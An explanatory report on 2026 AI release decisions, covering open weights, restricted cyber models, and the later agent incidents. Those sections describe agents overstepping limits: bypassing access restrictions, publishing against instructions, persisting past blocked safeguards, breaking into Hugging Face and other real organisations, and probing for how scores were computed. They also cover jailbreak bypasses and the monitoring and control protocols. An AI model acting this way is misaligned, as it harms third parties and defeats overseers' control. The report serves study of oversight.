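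Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the release. He argued that a few companies should not control superintelligence, and said Meta would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. He asked the US government to reduce the restrictions on training data that he said gave foreign developers an advantage. He also defended distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.

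On safety, he said that Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve its criteria for releasing models. This could matter, because directors who do not run the company have less at stake in a particular launch. However, they would be approving the criteria, and might never see the results for an individual model. Meta was also about to get less outside scrutiny. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the Trump administration had informed developers that month it would not run its voluntary safety tests on open-weight models. If that policy holds, the government will test only closed models, which developers can still correct after release.

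### How far open models trail closed ones

The case for withholding a model's weights depends heavily on how long closed models stay ahead of open ones. Withholding prevents little misuse if an open model will match the closed one within a few months, though it still gives other people those months to prepare. It protects much more if the gap is several years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much, but DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had clearly narrowed it.

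By August 2026 Chinese companies had the strongest open models. The Straits Times' report was generous in describing Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivalling the best American systems. In September Kimi K3 scored 44 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, while the leading closed models scored 53. A difference in points does not translate directly into months, and the 2025 estimate may be out of date, so the best available answer is that open models trail by a few months to a year.

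These figures measure general ability on public tests. An open model could be further behind on the long, practical tasks that matter most for an attack, or closer if its developer has specialised in them. The estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's release, although the company may have been using the model internally for months before then.

If open models were no more than a year behind, models as capable as ChatGPT agent were available by the summer of 2026 without the biological safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in 2025. Wallace and colleagues had already written that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace, and that society would need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

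Restraint by American companies would not prevent this on its own, because the strongest open models now come from China. But restraint might slow it down, because part of the open models' progress may depend on API access that closed companies sell. Through distillation, other developers can use a closed model's API to train their own models without seeing its weights.

### What changed each company's mind

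OpenAI's move away from openness in 2023 and its partial return in 2025 both followed competitive pressure. It hid GPT-4's design when it was ahead, and Sutskever said that rivals were the main reason. It returned to open weights after DeepSeek showed that an open model could compete with OpenAI's own products. OpenAI collected good evidence about gpt-oss, but only after announcing that it would publish an open model. That evidence could have stopped the release and probably contributed to the delay, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted to release an open model.

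OpenAI could not take back gpt-oss's weights once they were public, and this influenced how it handled the release. The company retrained the model as an attacker would, which it would have had less reason to do for a product it could correct later. It also chose a model well short of its best, and kept GPT-5, which it launched two days later, closed. Keeping its best model closed also protected its revenue, so OpenAI did not have to choose between safety and income.

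Meta had weaker evidence for changing course. The leak, the military use of Llama and the absence of any known catastrophe provided some evidence about open weights, but all of it was available before Zuckerberg changed his tone in 2025. Openness had suited Meta when it wanted to weaken its rivals' hold on the market and had nothing to lose by giving models away. It suited Meta less once the company had spent heavily on a model it hoped would lead the field, and suited it again when Chinese developers dominated open models and American businesses were looking for cheaper ones.

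A concern about irreversible harm could also explain why Meta opened the small Glimmer and kept the stronger Muse Spark closed, but it fits less well with the plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2. In August, Zuckerberg argued for openness mainly by citing competition with China and the danger of concentrated power, and neither makes a capable model safer to publish than it was in April. Meta could justify the change by running a study like OpenAI's. It would retrain Muse Spark 1.2 for harmful purposes and publish the results before the weights, because it could not withdraw the weights if the results were bad.

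## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: release to selected users only (2026)

In April 2026, the month Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose language model, but Anthropic had found that it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its 7 April announcement, that it would give the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. By the end of the month, OpenAI had announced its own restricted model for cybersecurity.

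### Why defenders need a head start

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone misuse it, for example to read other people's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Defenders have to find a vulnerability before they can fix it, and they often write an exploit to prove that it is real and serious. Attackers do the same work, so a model that refuses all such requests helps neither attackers nor defenders. The filters against biological weapons also block some answers that would be useful to researchers, but software defenders need the dangerous ability itself.

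Attackers can use a vulnerability as soon as they find it, but defenders have to confirm it, write a fix, test the fix and persuade users to install it. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing a vulnerability to leave time for this. If both sides got the same powerful model on the same day, attackers could have an advantage for months. Restricted release can give defenders the model first, but this helps only if they fix the important flaws before attackers get a similar model.

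### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's partners at the launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also opened the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could use it to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software.

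Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the release. It said other developers would soon have models with similar abilities and some might release them carelessly, so defenders had to start early. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous requests, and wanted to try new ones on a weaker model first.

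Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers had patched both, so outsiders could check them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a hash, a short string calculated from a description of the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the description hasn't been changed.

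### What the British tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. Its hardest tests were "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model had to attack in many steps. In one, a corporate network called "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

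AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the newer version was more reliable. But in 3 of 10 attempts it also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. This is less reassuring for organisations without a security team.

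AISI had tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

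### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it repeated that it had not yet developed these safeguards, and it extended access to about 150 more organisations, including providers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class.

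Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only Glasswing partners could use, but the two had different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5.

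Anthropic's statements of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile, but the first partly explains the discrepancy. In it, Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, and blocked many harmless requests by design. Anthropic had also doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. The company said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even with safeguards that were too broad.

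There was some evidence that the safeguards worked. They stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive tasks when nobody tried to get around them. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them first. To help, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, a change it said carried "real costs".

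Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Since then, Anthropic had learned something about how well its classifiers worked. It had much less reason to think the world's software was now safe, because maintainers had patched few of the flaws it had reported. Anthropic based its decision to release Fable 5 on the safeguards rather than on defenders' progress in repairing software.

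### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, an export control, included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

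The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It added that recalling a model for such a finding would essentially halt all releases if regulators applied the same standard to every developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a later test in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model in the test, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also write the demonstration.

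Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read it at Anthropic's request and agreed with the company. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report" (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). A temporary suspension could have been a reasonable precaution while officials worked out how serious the bypass was, because Anthropic could restore access later. But the order also cut defenders off from Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

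To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for official tests. It proposed that developers score jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge the Amazon report.

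Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls against frontier models. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the settlement as a "fragile truce". Anthropic made Fable 5 more restrictive because of government pressure. It had not changed its mind about the danger, and still maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

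### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI restricted its models in stages, using the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, just as it had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Altman said OpenAI would begin giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders" within days (Neowin (2026)).

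In early August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It delayed the release and halted any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 10 August, it released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders and expanded its access programme, Daybreak. The programme now had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defenders and Daybreak Red for customers authorised to test systems by breaking into them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argued that defenders needed the best models before attackers could use AI at scale.

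Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into frequent refusals. In OpenAI's own test, the restricted-access version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Most of that gap probably came from refusals rather than a lack of ability. Public safety therefore depended heavily on safeguards that could fail and on checks of who was using the restricted-access version.

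OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Business customers in Daybreak got it first, and ChatGPT subscribers and API users were to follow within days (Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

By autumn, both companies were selling a public version and a less restricted one:

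| Developer and date | Available to the public | Available to vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, June | Claude Fable 5, with a weaker model answering cyber requests | Claude Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI, August | GPT-5.6, which refuses most advanced cyber requests | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI, September to November | GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced cyber requests | GPT-6 Cyber |

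The August halt is good evidence that the Preparedness Framework affected OpenAI's behaviour, because the company interrupted work on its most important product before anyone outside could use it. But OpenAI launched the product less than four weeks after the halt, and it decided for itself when its controls were good enough.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It refuses fewer requests than Astra, and OpenAI says it also does better on most cyber tasks when Astra agrees to try them. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting known flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

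Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with several generations of AI models. The researchers also developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. That search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per vulnerability, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

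OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, whereas it had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High. It first released the new model only to selected Daybreak Red customers because of concerns that it could greatly increase cyberattacks if the wrong people got it (Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). By default, API requests must come from approved networks, which makes a stolen password less useful.

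Vetting customers does not help if the model attacks something its user never authorised, as OpenAI's agents had done that July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* says the company trained the new model to stay within the limits researchers set. In a test that offered it an out-of-bounds target, the model attacked in 0.07% of runs without special safety instructions and in none with them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber had gone out of bounds in 5.51% of runs, but cautions that OpenAI's results have had little independent verification.

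### How many flaws defenders repaired

The main purpose of Project Glasswing was to give defenders time, so its success depends on how many flaws they repaired. The best public figures concern open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. They come from its disclosure dashboard, as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded it in May and as Anthropic (2026) updated it in November:

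| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without patches tripled between the two dates, even though the share with patches doubled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in that time, or about three a day, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining 4,458. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic does not hear about every patch and some reports will turn out to be mistaken or unimportant. The figures cover flaws found by all of Anthropic's models, not only Mythos Preview.

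Finding flaws had become much easier, but people still had to check and repair them. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in a May update that some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

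Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, examined the data after nearly five months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. In 18 cases, maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity still considered AI tools very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

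Companies that owned the code they were searching did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, though Anthropic gave no total for repairs. Business customers also patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so some of the benefit did not require a restricted model.

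OpenAI sent maintainers proposed patches with 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber. Reports differ on how many flaws maintainers had fixed by the launch. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says they had patched everything, while Help Net Security says Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws.

The head start was useful, but defenders spent much more of it finding flaws than repairing them. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its own model and $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. In hindsight, a larger share of cash would probably have done more good, because few people were available to review the results and repair the flaws.

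### Large companies, publicity and rivals

Most of the organisations Anthropic named at the launch were among the world's largest companies. The security vendors among them could improve their own products with a model that smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic could reply that repairing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update. This is a good reason to start with makers of widely used software, but starting there does little for a small hospital whose own network has weaknesses nobody has looked for.

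Anthropic widened access in June and opened three tiers to qualifying security professionals on 6 October. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. These measures help, but Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced tools. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them worse equipped than attackers, who could remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

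Critics also suspected Anthropic of using scarcity as advertising, as others had suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. It also objected that Anthropic asked for people's trust while withholding the details. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) reported that another automated system produced eight findings in a two-minute run costing $0.75, and that two of them matched flaws Anthropic had showcased. It advised companies not to pay extra for Mythos without independent verification.

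Those matches were in finding flaws, which is easier than exploiting them. AISI's tests and Mozilla's results are also evidence that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models and wasn't just well marketed. But restricted access made Anthropic's claims harder to check. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available when it came out.

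Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, which suggests it was sincere, but it may have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone anyway. Mythos Preview cost customers two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5 later did, and Anthropic limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 because it was unsure it had enough capacity. It did not mention capacity as a reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April.

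Rivals caught up quickly, at least by one measure. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released by the end of April, finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as the first version of Mythos Preview had. But that range tests attacks on a network, not the discovery of unknown flaws, and in May Mythos Preview was still the strongest model on two new tests of writing exploits. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. It saw this as a reason to restrict release, since defenders would need to be ready by then. That argument only works if defenders can repair the flaws in that time, and in open-source software they were far from doing so.

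### How the evidence differs from 2019

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 for reasons similar to Anthropic's for restricting Mythos Preview. Both companies feared misuse, expected others to build comparable models and wanted to give people time to prepare. But OpenAI was guessing at the danger when it made its decision, and its partners' studies came only afterward.

In 2026 Anthropic could cite specific flaws that maintainers had confirmed and repaired. A government institute had tested the model on tasks that earlier models had failed, and could compare the results with three years of earlier ones. Defenders could use the delay to fix flaws, and outsiders could count how many they had fixed. OpenAI had no similar way to measure progress during its delay of GPT-2, because there was no equivalent of a software patch for convincing fake news.

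Anthropic also kept its models on servers it controlled or offered them through cloud providers. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it could therefore withdraw Fable 5 within hours, even if the reason was weak.

Evidence of how much harm the restrictions prevented is still poor. AISI's ranges had no defenders, and a vulnerability does no damage until someone exploits it. Patch counts do not show how many users installed the patches or how many attacks they stopped. Anthropic also did not set a measurable condition for ending the restriction. It said in April that it needed better safeguards but did not say how well they would have to perform, so outsiders could not tell in June whether Fable 5 had met the standard or Anthropic had lowered it.

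## Risk before release: agent incidents and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (2026)

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra because of what outsiders might do with them. In 2026 both companies found that their models could also be dangerous before release. During tests and training runs, models had entered other organisations' systems. They were working as agents, running programs and using tools for long periods without a person approving each step, and had gone beyond what anyone had permitted. The companies therefore also had to decide whether a model was safe enough for their own staff to use, or to continue training.

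OpenAI's written rules only partly covered the period before release. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies to released models and covers internal use only when a model might get around human oversight.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let a limited number of staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong.

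Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI set it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The challenge's instructions tell entrants to submit publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed those instead, got past the restrictions on outside access, and published its method. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and continued after a safeguard had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI could not rely on approving actions one at a time.

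OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason and tried to get into some belonging to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

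OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Some evidence supports this. The company found the failures while few people were using the model and could withdraw it at once. It also found that the model behaved more safely in use when it did better on tests based on real failures.

OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge. The result was harmless and perhaps useful, since other people learned a better training method. Still, OpenAI could not take the method back, just as it could not recall published weights. If the model had published private data or a working exploit, OpenAI would have discovered the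 fault only after the harm was done.

The GitHub submission also does little to show that only deployment reveals such failures, because it happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI had given the model a long, realistic task to measure its ability, and the task happened to expose a safety problem. OpenAI had no safety test of similar length. The episode supports Collingridge's advice to take small, reversible steps, but a test is reversible only if the model cannot affect anything outside it.

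### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July 2026. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found the same day that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment it believed it had cut off from the internet. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, on about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. An internal service that the agents had misused broke down on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat this as a security incident the next day. The agents still attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

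The agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation calculated its scores, not to steal the answers. They seem to have been pursuing the task OpenAI gave them, using methods it had not allowed.

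OpenAI had assumed that isolation would contain the models. It had also focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The July agents were part of an evaluation, so they belonged to neither group. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, acknowledges that the monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools.

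The company first stopped all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then let tasks resume one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

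### The rules of August 2026

In the August post, OpenAI said its research now required stronger isolation for any program that ran model-written code, and it removed shared services that agents might exploit. It also wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, where it had previously relied more on tests near the end.

The monitoring rules were the most specific. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules cover reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6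 Sol, and all tool use by Astra.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not intend to pass this cost on to customers. The company also said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

This is fairly good evidence that the intrusion changed OpenAI's behaviour. The company acted within weeks, at some expense and just before its most important launch of the year. But it also had a second reason to act, because it had found on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The two-week pause covered all the latest models OpenAI intended to release, which was more than its rules required for Astra alone. OpenAI had promised to revise the Preparedness Framework but had not yet done so.

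### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that harmful software published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

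Anthropic had assumed that the models could reach only practice targets. Unlike people who choose to use an early chatbot, the organisations that the models entered bore the risk of an experiment they had not agreed to join and knew nothing about.

In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Less than two weeks earlier, The Next Web had reported that the company said it did not need to slow down. Both may be true, since a company can pause its riskiest environments and continue other training. Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Because three developers reported such incidents in one year, it is hard to attribute them to a mistake peculiar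 to OpenAI.

### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI soon had to test its new rules. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the block on internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking the alert three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after about two and a half hours.

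Detection had improved a lot since July, when OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. But the staff took much longer to act than the August rules intended. If this alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, they should have paused the run within half an hour unless they could show it was a false alarm. The isolation had also failed again, although OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening it.

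OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also gives the length of the halt as 11 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said in mid-November that training had "only recently resumed", which suggests some work may have stayed on hold for longer. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote on 30 November that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

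A question to a chatbot did little harm by itself, but OpenAI probably halted so much work because it could not be sure the next agent to escape would do something equally minor. By then it also knew of worse cases, in which its agents had improperly accessed websites of US federal agencies and an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI apologised to Australia for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

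In November, California sued OpenAI (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", but that total does not show how serious each incident was.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to give a written justification for continuing a frontier training run, ideally in the form of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is acceptably safe in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training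 as part of development.

A safety case requires a company to show that a model's danger is acceptable before continuing, whereas a threshold rule lets the company continue until a test shows that the model is dangerous. An inconclusive result therefore counts against going ahead under a safety case. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken this approach to biological risk in 2025.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers guidelines for what a safety case should contain. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines begin with the training tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so a model that gets one by cheating may learn to cheat more often. Developers should therefore remove tasks that reward cheating, and to discourage it further, penalise attempts to exploit the test. They should also use partly trained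 versions of the new model to attack its own isolated environment, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

In another guideline, OpenAI recommended that the automated graders used in training not see the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If graders punish a model for writing that it plans to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and the monitors would lose a useful warning.

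OpenAI also wanted several senior managers to review each case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that performance reviews for the managers responsible for a run would take its safety into account, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody confirmed an urgent alert in time. The automatic pause would address the sort of delay that occurred on 20 September.

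A veto would give these managers more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. But they still work for the company that wants to train the model, and may have helped plan the run. The veto's effect would also depend heavily on how strong an argument they demand. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow. The argument for one training run may therefore apply only partly to the next.

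The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only. They leave out internal use, where OpenAI said it had found the failures of its long-horizon model.

### From training to release: the account of 18 November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the whole path from training to public release. By then the company said it had introduced safety cases as part of its process. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next:

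| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

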